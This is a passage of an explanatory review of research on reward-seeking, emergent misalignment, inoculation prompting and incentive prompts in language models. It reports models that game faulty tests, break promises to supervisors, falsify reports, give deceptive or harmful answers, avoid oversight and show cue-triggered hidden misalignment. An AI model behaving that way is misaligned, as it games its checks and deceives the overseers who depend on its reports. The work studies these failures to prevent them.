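*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports a result that resembles tampering. Its models wrote an answer and a grade for that answer, and in the relevant set-up the grade served as their training reward. The grades rose beyond what the answers deserved. The models were influencing their own reward, but the update would have produced the same result in a network with no interest in reward, because writing a high grade was one of the actions being trained and always produced a high reward.

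### Evidence of reward-seeking in a real training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing why a model acts as it does. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. For the other copy, the team swapped the two preferences. The documents described what each party favours but never showed a model acting on it.

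In one test, researchers used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
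| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also measured how often the model sided with the grader when users, company leaders or European law favored a different coding style on a harmless matter, such as single or double quotation marks. The model generally sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed little. This makes it less likely that the late version was simply better at absorbing documents.

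Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The ordinary version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its style towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of them. The documents also needed extensive refinement before the method worked reliably, and adding beliefs this way may change a model in other ways.

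The result also doesn't settle Turner's predictions. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their models followed the grader's supposed preferences, but the main tests didn't let them choose between finishing a task and getting a higher reward signal. The self-grading experiment doesn't meet Turner's conditions either, so both predictions appear to remain open.

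Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that would provide more direct evidence about them. Developers would give a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that cares only about the present task should do so, but it might suspect a trick and decline, so a refusal would be only weak evidence that the model isn't a reward-seeker.

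### How a reward-seeker would bring back extrinsic motivation

Turner's distinction between training reward and pay holds as long as expected reward plays no part in the network's choices, but in a reward-seeker it does. If the model can work out from the task what a grader would favour, the prospect of reward influences it before it acts, as an offered incentive influences a person. This can happen even if the model never sees the reward value that the algorithm uses. Judged by its behaviour, such a model is extrinsically motivated.

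Reward can still be withdrawn from a reward-seeking model, because its behavior depends on whether it believes someone is grading, and that belief can change while the weights stay fixed. Redwood Research finds it hard to say what such a model would do in deployment, where there may be no reward to seek. It might behave as if training had never ended, since it can seldom be sure that it has. Developers might also keep training it on real work. But if the model were honest only because graders reward honesty, convincing it that nobody was grading would remove its reason to be honest, just as Deci's students lost one of their reasons for solving puzzles when the money to pay them ran out.

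This would count as crowding out only if the model would otherwise have stayed honest without a grader. In the model with q and L, the older skill remains but goes unused, so it might return once reasoning about reward had no information to use. A real network might instead have lost the disposition through changes to shared weights, or never have had it. The o3 results can't distinguish these possibilities because they compare early and late stages of training for capability. A test of crowding out would start with a model that is already honest, reward one copy for honesty, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two where neither predicts a grade.

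## Training experiments: does the stated reason for a behaviour change what is learned?

Lepper's nursery school children all drew with the same pens, but those promised a certificate for drawing drew less afterwards. Researchers have run loosely similar experiments on language models. They train copies of a model on the same behaviour, give some copies a reason for it in the prompt, and then test every copy without that reason. Most of these researchers wanted to stop models from picking up bad behaviour, so they did not directly test whether rewarding a good disposition weakens it. But their experiments do show whether a model learns something different from the same behaviour when the prompt gives an outside reason for it.

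### How one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by lying or giving harmful advice. They called this spread of bad behaviour from narrow training emergent misalignment. It can happen because a network's behaviours share weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on a set of ordinary questions and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled the coding tasks.

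The user's stated reason for wanting the code strongly affected what the model learned. Betley's team trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. That copy behaved well on the ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the flawed code without implying bad intentions. This resembles the social meaning of an incentive, since the action stays the same and only its interpretation changes.

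### Inoculation prompting step by step

Inoculation prompting is a training method based on this observation. The developer adds an instruction requesting or permitting an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves it out when the model goes into use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a harmless example.

Researchers took short maths questions and had a language model rewrite the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learned both habits and kept them in conversations on other subjects. To teach the capitals without the Spanish, the researchers used inoculation, which meant adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training question and leaving the answers unchanged. When the instruction was removed after training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied to new questions in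 English and often in capitals, although none of the training answers were in English.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it with two prompts that had not appeared in its inoculated training. One described the model as a helpful assistant, and the other added an instruction to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals (helpful / concise) | Spanish without capitals (helpful / concise) |
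|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 35% / 75% | 4% / 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% / 0% | 100% / 96% |

The model with the neutral instruction seldom showed one habit alone because it had learned both. Each instruction that named a habit mainly suppressed that habit. If the extra instruction had merely made the test prompt unfamiliar, both habits should have faded together. But the separation was imperfect. With the plainer prompt, the model inoculated against Spanish gave capitalised English answers only about a third of the time, and in GPT-4.1 the same instruction interfered with learning to capitalise.

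Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using three sets of training examples: flawed code, specification gaming, and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even the odd tastes led the model to misbehave elsewhere. The same instruction, which told the model it was malicious, greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow habits they were trained on. The inoculated coding model, for example, still wrote flawed code. A placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of errors in the code, did not help.

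### Why an expected behaviour teaches less

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how likely the training examples already are under the model. As in the policy gradient illustration, fine-tuning on an example changes the network only slightly if it already gives the demonstrated answer a high probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish answers likely, which leaves little error for training to correct, so the model's general choice of language hardly changes. The prompt doesn't make capital letters likely, so training has to change the model to produce them.

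They tested this by using earlier training to give an instruction its meaning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt called it Alice and Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Next they trained it on German answers under one of several prompts. When the training prompt called it only a helpful assistant, the model began speaking German even when called Bob. When the training prompt called it Alice, the model still spoke Spanish when called Bob. Without the first stage, in which the model learned to expect German from Alice, the name didn't stop the German from spreading. Calling the model Alice had a weaker effect in a version that used capital letters instead of German, so such an expectation isn't always enough.

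Models can pass on preferences through seemingly unrelated data. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. A copy trained on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent before. Telling the copy during training that it loved owls prevented the increase, and so did telling it that it hated them, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Hatred of owls is no reason to favour them, so the copy can't have been weighing up reasons for its apparent taste. The researchers suspect that the training mainly made the word "owl" more prominent. They describe these results as preliminary, but the results suggest that an instruction can be effective without working as an explanation.

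### When the instruction asks for more than the examples show

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method independently. *Inoculation Prompting* tested it on four tasks where the training examples taught something useful along with something unwanted. In one, a model learned from programming answers that all passed the visible test by hardcoding its result. Some training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test. With two of the four such instructions tried, the trained model still wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a particular programming language, were much less effective.

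In another task, users proposed solutions to arithmetic problems. The users were always right in the training examples, so the model learned to agree with them even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the solution was correct reduced this habit, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the trained model give less praise but did not make it less likely to agree. As with the Spanish and the capitals, an instruction given during training tended to reduce the particular behaviour it asked for.

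If expectation explains the effect, an instruction that draws out more of a behaviour before training should protect better against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found that the two were correlated, at 0.57 for gaming tests, 0.57 for agreeing with mistaken users, 0.69 for hostile replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But in one model that had not learned to follow instructions, none of the inoculating instructions drew out any gaming before training, yet they still reduced the gaming it learned. In a blog post about the work, Wichers and colleagues suggest that this model followed instructions poorly, but that leaves part of the protection unexplained. The model may have learned to follow the instruction early in training, or the instruction may protect in some other way.

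Wichers and colleagues also give a simple formula for what happens to a trait:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the examples − level the instruction already produces)

The constant k measures how fully the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most traits. In an invented example, the model shows a trait at level 20 on a scale of 100 when nobody asks for it, the examples show it at 80, and k is 1.

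| Level under the training prompt, before training | Change from training | Level afterwards without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no instruction) | +60 | 80 |
| 70 | +10 | 30 |
| 95 | −15 | 5 |

In the second row, the instruction keeps most of the new trait from forming. In the third, the instruction calls for more of the trait than the examples contain, so training teaches the model to show less of it, and the trait ends up below its original level of 20. Wichers and colleagues report one such case and call it over-inoculation.

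Over-inoculation looks more like what happened to the nursery school children, because it weakens an existing tendency, but it requires examples that show less of the trait than the instruction produces. A developer who rewards as much honesty as possible would not create that situation, since the rewarded level could never be lower than the level the model already shows. The danger would come from combining a prompt that demands exaggerated honesty with examples of ordinary honesty.

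An instruction can also keep a good trait from forming. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on examples that were both empathetic and playful, and tried to inoculate against the playfulness by instructing the model to be playful. The instruction also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. This result gives some support to the earlier illustration, in which a network always trained with a cue to be honest learned less honesty that carried over to situations without the cue.

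### Inoculation compared with discounting in people

In both discounting and inoculation, a visible outside cause makes behaviour less attributable to the agent's own character. The model answered in Spanish because of an instruction in the prompt, so the answer is weaker evidence of which language it generally uses. Tan and colleagues use similar language when they suggest that an instruction "explains away" the apparent malice in the training examples.

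But the process they describe doesn't require the steps that self-perception does. The instruction only has to raise the probability of the answer, which shrinks the update. This would happen even in a network with no representation of itself. Some networks may represent what kind of assistant they are, and training may change that representation, but explaining the inoculation results doesn't require assuming this.

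Discounting weakened an interest that the children already had, whereas Tan's and Wichers's models mostly lacked the unwanted trait to begin with, and the instruction kept them from learning it. In these experiments, both teams trained their models to imitate fixed examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so no reward was involved.

### A permissive prompt and a professed belief

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used reinforcement learning to compare two ways of giving a model an outside reason, either through a permissive instruction in the training prompt or through a belief the model acquired before training began.

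The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately faulty tests. An honest solution would fail these tests, so the model could earn reward only by gaming them. The prompt described two ways to do this: ending the program before the tests ran or hardcoding the expected results. They used a policy gradient method with the group's average reward as the baseline.

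Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour with ten scores, covering behaviour such as deceiving users, helping with harmful requests, and acting against people to gain influence or avoid oversight. The model's average score rose as it learned to game the tests, but did not rise in this way in runs where it never learned to do so.

The researchers then repeated the training with permissive prompts. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In another, they told it that gaming the tests would help developers find weaknesses and counted as good behaviour. The models still learned to game the tests, but in other situations they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to game them.

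The other approach was synthetic document finetuning, in which developers train a model on invented articles, reports and other texts that treat some claim as true. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, totalling about 200 million word fragments, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary texts. The documents presented specification gaming as acceptable and useful because it shows developers where their tests are weak. A developer might prefer this to a permissive prompt because a belief could protect the model in later training that the developer doesn't control.

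By the usual measures, the model came to believe the claim. Jose and Stastny asked it direct questions, gave it tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly, told it to doubt what it had recently learned, and had another model argue against it. They also showed it answers that gamed tests, including answers from the training runs, and asked what it thought of them. In every group of tests, it expressed the belief or approved of gaming far more often than the original model did.

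They then trained this model on the faulty problems without a permissive prompt. If its belief about gaming had worked as the permissive prompt did, misbehaviour should have stayed low. Instead, the four runs with the documents ended with average misbehaviour scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. The models trained on the documents scored worse on all ten measures.

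Part of the difference arose before reinforcement learning. On one of the ten measures, a scenario about avoiding oversight, the documents alone raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny don't know why, and other researchers have criticised this kind of scenario as unrealistic. Leaving out this measure gives a fairer picture of the reward's effect.

| Average score without the oversight scenario | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to game tests |
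|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Documents presenting gaming as acceptable | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The score rose by 0.134 in the model that approved of gaming, about four times as much as in the model without the documents. Training the same model on sound problems, where it couldn't game the tests, raised its score only to 0.334. So most of the increase came with learning to game tests rather than with further training in general.

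The models with the documents also began gaming sooner, but they didn't necessarily receive more updates towards it. Updates stopped once all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so each run went through roughly one transition from honest attempts to gaming, regardless of when it happened.

### Why the belief did not protect the model

Jose and Stastny argue that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. Ordinary pretraining text presumably links cheating on tests with broader misconduct. Training on the documents led the model to speak well of gaming, but it may have left that link in place, or even strengthened it, because the documents discussed gaming and misalignment together so often.

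A second experiment supports the part about new associations. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that game specifications also tend to judge right and wrong by outcomes. Learning to game tests did not noticeably shift a model that had not been trained on them towards such judgments. But a model trained on the documents and then on the faulty problems gave reasons based on outcomes more often than after either kind of training alone. Unlike the first set, these documents changed what the model learned from gaming tests.

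The two experiments differ in other ways besides whether an association was new. One aimed to prevent a change and the other to cause one, and a leaning in ethical reasoning is a milder trait than broad misconduct. The first set of documents may also have been a poor match for the training. Jose and Stastny print a sample that praises AI systems for finding a loophole and telling people about it, but the model was rewarded in training for using the loophole. A model that had absorbed the sample's argument would still have reason to disapprove of gaming that goes unreported. However, the model approved of the answers it would be trained on, even without any report to the developers. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific ways of gaming, or a much larger collection, might have worked better. They also tested only one model and one set of problems.

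The permissive prompt is the more important result for the question of social meaning. Training rewarded gaming the tests in both cases, but one or two sentences about what the action meant determined whether it led to misconduct elsewhere. A network can therefore have a working equivalent of social meaning that affects training as well as its reply to a prompt. This counts against the claim that networks are immune because an incentive can't mean anything to them. However, the permissive prompts may have worked by making gaming more likely rather than by making it acceptable, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

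The documents make it harder to learn what a reward means to a model by asking it. Jose and Stastny's model said that gaming was good, defended that view in argument and approved of its own gaming, yet the reward changed it as though gaming were bad. People's reports of their own interest are also an imperfect guide, but what this model learned contradicted the view it professed.

Jose and Stastny cite other work with similar results. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents to training on a set of written rules did not improve alignment. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on documents about aligned behaviour improved a model's scores in tests similar to the documents, but that the benefit often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training.

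### Whether the trait has gone or is waiting for a cue

The evidence for inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in realistic training. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment with open models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that result but found a benefit in their own set-up. The method therefore works in some conditions, but nobody has established which differences between the experiments matter.

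Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke raise a deeper objection. They argue that an inoculated model may learn to show the behaviour when the instruction is present and withhold it when the instruction is absent, which they call conditionalisation. This is a confound because experimenters train the inoculated model with one prompt and test it with another, while an ordinary model often has similar prompts in both stages. Some of the apparent protection could therefore come from the change of prompt, whatever the instruction says.

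The results with placebo and unrelated instructions partly answer this objection, because those instructions also changed the prompt between training and testing but gave much less protection. The results don't show that the inoculated model lacks the trait, though. An instruction that describes the behaviour may be an easier cue for the model to learn than one about programming languages.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment by adding cues from training to the test prompts. Betley's model that wrote flawed code for teaching purposes had seemed safe, and a GPT-4.1 version also behaved well on the ordinary questions. When the questions included remarks about preparing material for a class, the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. A GPT-4o version did so 0.3 per cent of the time, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

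In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted the life of a notorious historical figure. The model trained without inoculation claimed to be this person in 31 per cent of replies when asked its name. The team inoculated ten other copies by including an instruction during training to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of them almost never claimed the identity without the instruction, but did so nearly every time when it was restored. Other prompts also triggered the claim, including a request to be funny when roleplaying and even an order never to adopt unexpected characters.

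The model's response to the opposite instruction is hard to explain as a judgment about reasons, because an order not to adopt a character gives no excuse for adopting one. The shared words seem to have acted as a cue, much as the word "owl" did in Tan's experiment. With a different inoculating instruction, though, the persona returned only when the test prompt was very close to the original.

These experiments mostly used answers that the model had not written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by having models write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained with an instruction that asked for wrong answers, then added the same instruction to prompts on unrelated topics.

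| Model and training answers | Misaligned answers when the instruction returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answers from another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers from another model, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers from another model, with written reasoning | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved the problem, but this method did not reliably help every model. Training on answers that included written reasoning helped more. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning repeats the harmless explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game, which would make it a longer form of inoculation. However, training on answers with the reasoning removed and only its empty markers left brought the rate down to 6.3 per cent, so the format seems to account for some of the improvement.

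They think inoculation may have worked at Anthropic partly because models there learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. Gaming a test may also be less closely linked to misconduct than the behaviour in some of their own experiments. They did not use reinforcement learning, so their experiments do not show how much conditional misbehaviour remains in Anthropic's models.

Conditionalisation makes inoculation look less like discounting. A child who has discounted her interest in drawing should draw less in general, although the offer of another certificate may tempt her back for the prize. An inoculated model may still show the whole behaviour when given a suitable prompt. A good disposition could also depend on a cue, as honesty did in the earlier illustration.

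### Designs that take the effect for granted

Some proposed methods for training AI systems are already based on the assumption that the apparent reason for a behaviour affects what a model learns from it. Azarbal and colleagues generate a model's answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers with prompts that permit misbehaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches models to resist misbehaving even when instructions allow it. Permission to misbehave makes a good answer less expected, so by Tan's explanation the model has more to learn from it.

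Redwood Research has proposed giving models a "spillway" motivation, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Developers can't remove every flaw from the tests and graders that assign reward, so training will sometimes reward models for exploiting those flaws. Under the proposal, a model would have a fairly harmless motive for doing so, such as wanting to score well on the task at hand, and the reward would strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one.

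The spillway proposal accepts some extrinsic motivation to protect the rest of the model's character. Jose and Stastny's results give it mixed support. Their documents about ethical reasoning show that developers can influence in advance what a model learns from gaming tests. But the documents that presented gaming as acceptable, in an attempt to give it a harmless meaning, made matters worse. Developers who try to create a spillway motive with documents also cannot rely on the model's account of its motives to tell whether they have succeeded.

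Anthropic applies similar reasoning to good behaviour in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. In its example, Claude is taught to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this is not in the person's interest. Claude might then come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

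This is close to Bem's theory of self-perception, since the model draws a conclusion about its character from what it has learned to do. It also describes how rewarding apparently good conduct could damage a good disposition. Emergent misalignment makes the broad effect plausible, because narrow training can clearly change behaviour far from the training task. But Tan's explanation of such changes does not require the model to have a view of itself, and none of these experiments tested whether training a caring model on a rigid rule makes it care less.

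Anthropic's remedy is mostly to explain its reasons to Claude instead of imposing rules. Jose and Stastny note that Claude's constitution also includes a form of inoculation prompting. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, probably on a much larger scale than their 56,000 texts, so their failure does not show that the constitution will fail too. But their failure does mean that Claude's ability to state and defend Anthropic's reasons would be weak evidence that those reasons govern what it learns from later rewards.

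## Prompting experiments: offered incentives and the appearance of choice

A reward promised in a prompt is more like pay than a training reward is. Experiments with such promises don't change the model's weights, so they can't show how reinforcement learning affects its dispositions, but they can test whether the model has functional equivalents of people's reactions to pay, pressure and choice.

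Language models are pretrained on human writing, so a model offered money may respond as a person would, although it doesn't have to pay rent or run its own life.

The imitation argument also limits what the experiments can prove. An imitated reaction depends on whom the model is imitating, so it may change with the role in the prompt, whereas a need should persist across roles. A model can also imitate only what people have put into words. Most people expect payment to increase motivation, and Deci's experiments attracted attention partly because they found otherwise. A model that repeated the common opinion would report more motivation when a user offered it money, even for an activity that people would enjoy less after being paid for it.

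### A promised thousand dollars

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave 1,305 small tasks to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion. Before each task, the researchers asked the model how motivated it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they had it do the task or choose between two tasks. GPT-4o then graded the answers for effort and six other qualities.

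The ratings were largely consistent. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. The models rated coding tasks highly and repetitive ones low. When a model consistently preferred one task in a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average.

The team then placed one of ten short messages before the task description. Eight were meant to increase motivation, such as by promising $1,000 for success, threatening a punishment or appealing to a larger purpose. The other two described the task as meaningless or as too difficult to be worth the effort. All eight motivating messages raised the models' stated motivation, and the two discouraging ones lowered it by a larger amount.

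Three of the messages could apply to one task in a pair without affecting the other, so the researchers also used them in the choice test. If a message had no effect, the model would pick the task it was attached to about half the time.

| Model | Picked the task with $1,000 promised | Picked the task with punishment threatened | Picked the task described as futile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
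| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

The models' response to money looks like a person's, but their response to threats suggests another explanation. A person with a free choice might well avoid a task that carries a penalty for failure, yet three of the five models clearly favoured it. They may have thought the threat also applied if they skipped the task. Or they may have treated any mention of stakes as a sign that the user cared about that task, and picked it to be helpful. In that case, they could have picked the task offering $1,000 for the same reason, without treating the money as something to gain.

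Promising money also affected the models' work less than it affected their ratings and choices. The discouraging messages made answers shorter and worse in every model. The motivating messages had mixed effects, as some models appeared to make more effort and a few performed slightly better. Of these, threatening to take money away had the most consistent effect, raising stated motivation, effort and performance more than promising money did in every model except Llama. This pattern resembles people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

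The discouraging messages may not have worked by reducing motivation either. The one about futility ended with "there is no point in trying hard." An assistant trained to follow instructions could take this as permission to write less, in which case it would be giving a short answer out of obedience.

Nahum and colleagues came close to measuring free choice when they asked the model, after a task, how motivated it would be to do a similar one. If payment crowds out interest, the model should give a lower rating after doing the first task for a promised reward. But they collected this rating only when no message had preceded the task, so their experiment can't show whether the promise of money changed the models' stated interest in doing more.

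The experiments collected ratings of interest, separately from value, challenge, mastery and fear, under all ten messages. Comparing the interest ratings with and without the promised money would resemble the way psychologists use questionnaires with people. The main results, however, cover only how the messages changed overall motivation, which could rise because of the money even if interest in the task fell.

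Another part of the study supports the argument from imitation. The researchers asked 162 people to judge 60 of the tasks. Some estimated how motivated a typical person would be, and the rest estimated how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated with both sets of estimates, at 0.47 for people and 0.39 for AI, although the two sets had no clear relation to each other. Participants thought that volunteering at an animal shelter would motivate people but not AI systems, yet the models rated themselves highly motivated to do it. Since the models could not do this work, the rating presumably came from the way people write about volunteering.

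### Offers that leave the work unchanged

A model might respond little to offers of money but still respond to a reward it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used its choices to score each outcome. The scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the scoring, so each model's preferences were consistent.

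The models then competed to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt stated that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

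Zhou and Ackerman judged 8,400 such pairs. They ran three more comparisons to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice if they did.

| Comparison | Share of decided contests that the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make an effort against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
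| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

Offering preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since the result of 51.2 per cent is well within the range expected by chance. It also did not reliably help any single model on any one kind of writing. Urging a model to make an effort improved its work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer, and those reports proposed more concrete remedies.

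The result for harmful causes is harder to interpret. Even after the researchers excluded outright refusals, the models wrote worse for these causes, especially in grant proposals, where the harmful version won only 30 per cent of the time. So the expected consequences of success did affect how well the models wrote. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, and this training may weaken a model's writing even when it doesn't refuse outright.

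Performance probably stayed the same because the promised outcomes were not incentives for these models. In Frey and Jegen's theory, an incentive could also leave performance unchanged by pushing people to work harder while weakening their other motives by exactly as much, but that would be a strange coincidence across so many models and tasks. The promised outcomes also differed from wages, because any benefit went to other people and depended on winning a contest.

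In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered something more like a piece rate. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, solving small sudoku puzzles and counting the zeros in a table. Every model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt promised fifty cents for every correct answer, and another stated that there was no payment.

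Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the promised payment and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference of about 18 answers out of the 3,680 given under each prompt. Two other prompts told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment, and accuracy was 68.6 per cent whether or not they offered money. A few p-values in the paper's statistical tables are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, but the percentages alone show that any average effect was tiny.

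Gneezy and Rustichini's IQ test-takers did worse when offered a tiny payment, but Belotti's models did not. However, the tasks left little room for an effect. The models averaged 90 per cent or more on four of the eight tasks. They did badly on sudoku, counting zeros and copying strings of symbols, but the likely causes include trouble reading the image or keeping count, which greater willingness would not fix.

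Belotti and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that a promise of fifty cents doesn't affect accuracy on short problems with a single right answer. Their explanation, that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation, goes too far. A model can write a longer or shorter answer, and many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer it, so the amount of computation varies with how much they write. Zhou and Ackerman's instructions to make an effort also improved the work.

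Imitation also helps less on such problems. A model can easily write the motivation score that a well-paid person would give, or name the task that person would pick, but to match their extra correct answers it would have to solve more of the problems. This may be why telling the models that they were paid human participants made no difference, and why money affected the ratings and choices in Nahum's study more clearly than it affected performance.

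Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs, which used two models and 60 personal-assistant tasks. A policy that adjusted the agent's resources, such as the amount of computation, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at nearly five times the cost. Su argues that a promise counts as a real incentive only if it changes something the agent can use in deciding how to act. The comparison shows that resources matter more than words about rewards. It doesn't show that the agent worked harder to earn a reward, because extra computation could improve results as a better tool does, without the agent wanting it.

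### A job offer in the middle of an audit

Some offers do change a model's behaviour, though not always in the intended direction. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested twelve settings of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model acted as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should have set aside for losses such as unpaid customer debts. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million.

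After the model gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering evidence. In the versions relevant here, the objector was either the partner in charge of the audit or the client's chief financial officer. Some copies of the model heard only the objection, while others also heard a hint. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the model was the front runner. The financial officer mentioned that the company would soon be recruiting and had been impressed with the model's work. A third version replaced the hint with an irrelevant remark of about the same length, such as news that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

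Wang measured how far the model shifted its estimate in the direction the challenger wanted, as a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's. The hints did not increase this shift in any of the twelve settings. On average, the shift was 5.8 points smaller after a hint than after an irrelevant remark. The models also became 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to someone senior and 59 points more likely to name a threat to the auditor's independence. The whole study, including challenges from colleagues and outside reviewers, covered 9,050 trials.

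This resembles the Swiss survey in which an offer of compensation halved support for a nuclear waste site. In both cases the offer may have backfired because of what it conveyed. An auditor who hears about a job from the client during a dispute over the client's accounts has reason to suspect a bribe. The models' explanations fit this reading. In nearly every trial, the commercial models' explanations described the financial officer's hint as a threat to independence, but they seldom described the partner's hint that way. The profession's written code also lists employment with a client as a threat, but not promotion within the firm.

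The result is therefore good evidence that the social meaning of an offer can affect a current model. It is also what one would expect from a network trained on text about auditing standards, and nothing in it suggests that the models felt controlled. With the hint, the models deferred less to unsupported objections. They were at least as likely to keep an estimate until new evidence arrived, which is the disposition an audit firm would want to protect.

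Wang's comparison is weakened because both hints also praise the model. An early version of the partner's irrelevant remark implied approval of the model's working papers, and this alone made the model less willing to change its estimate. Compared with that remark, the hint reliably reduced the change in the estimate in only four settings. In the others, praise may explain why the models changed their estimates less. Praise less easily explains why the models began to mention independence.

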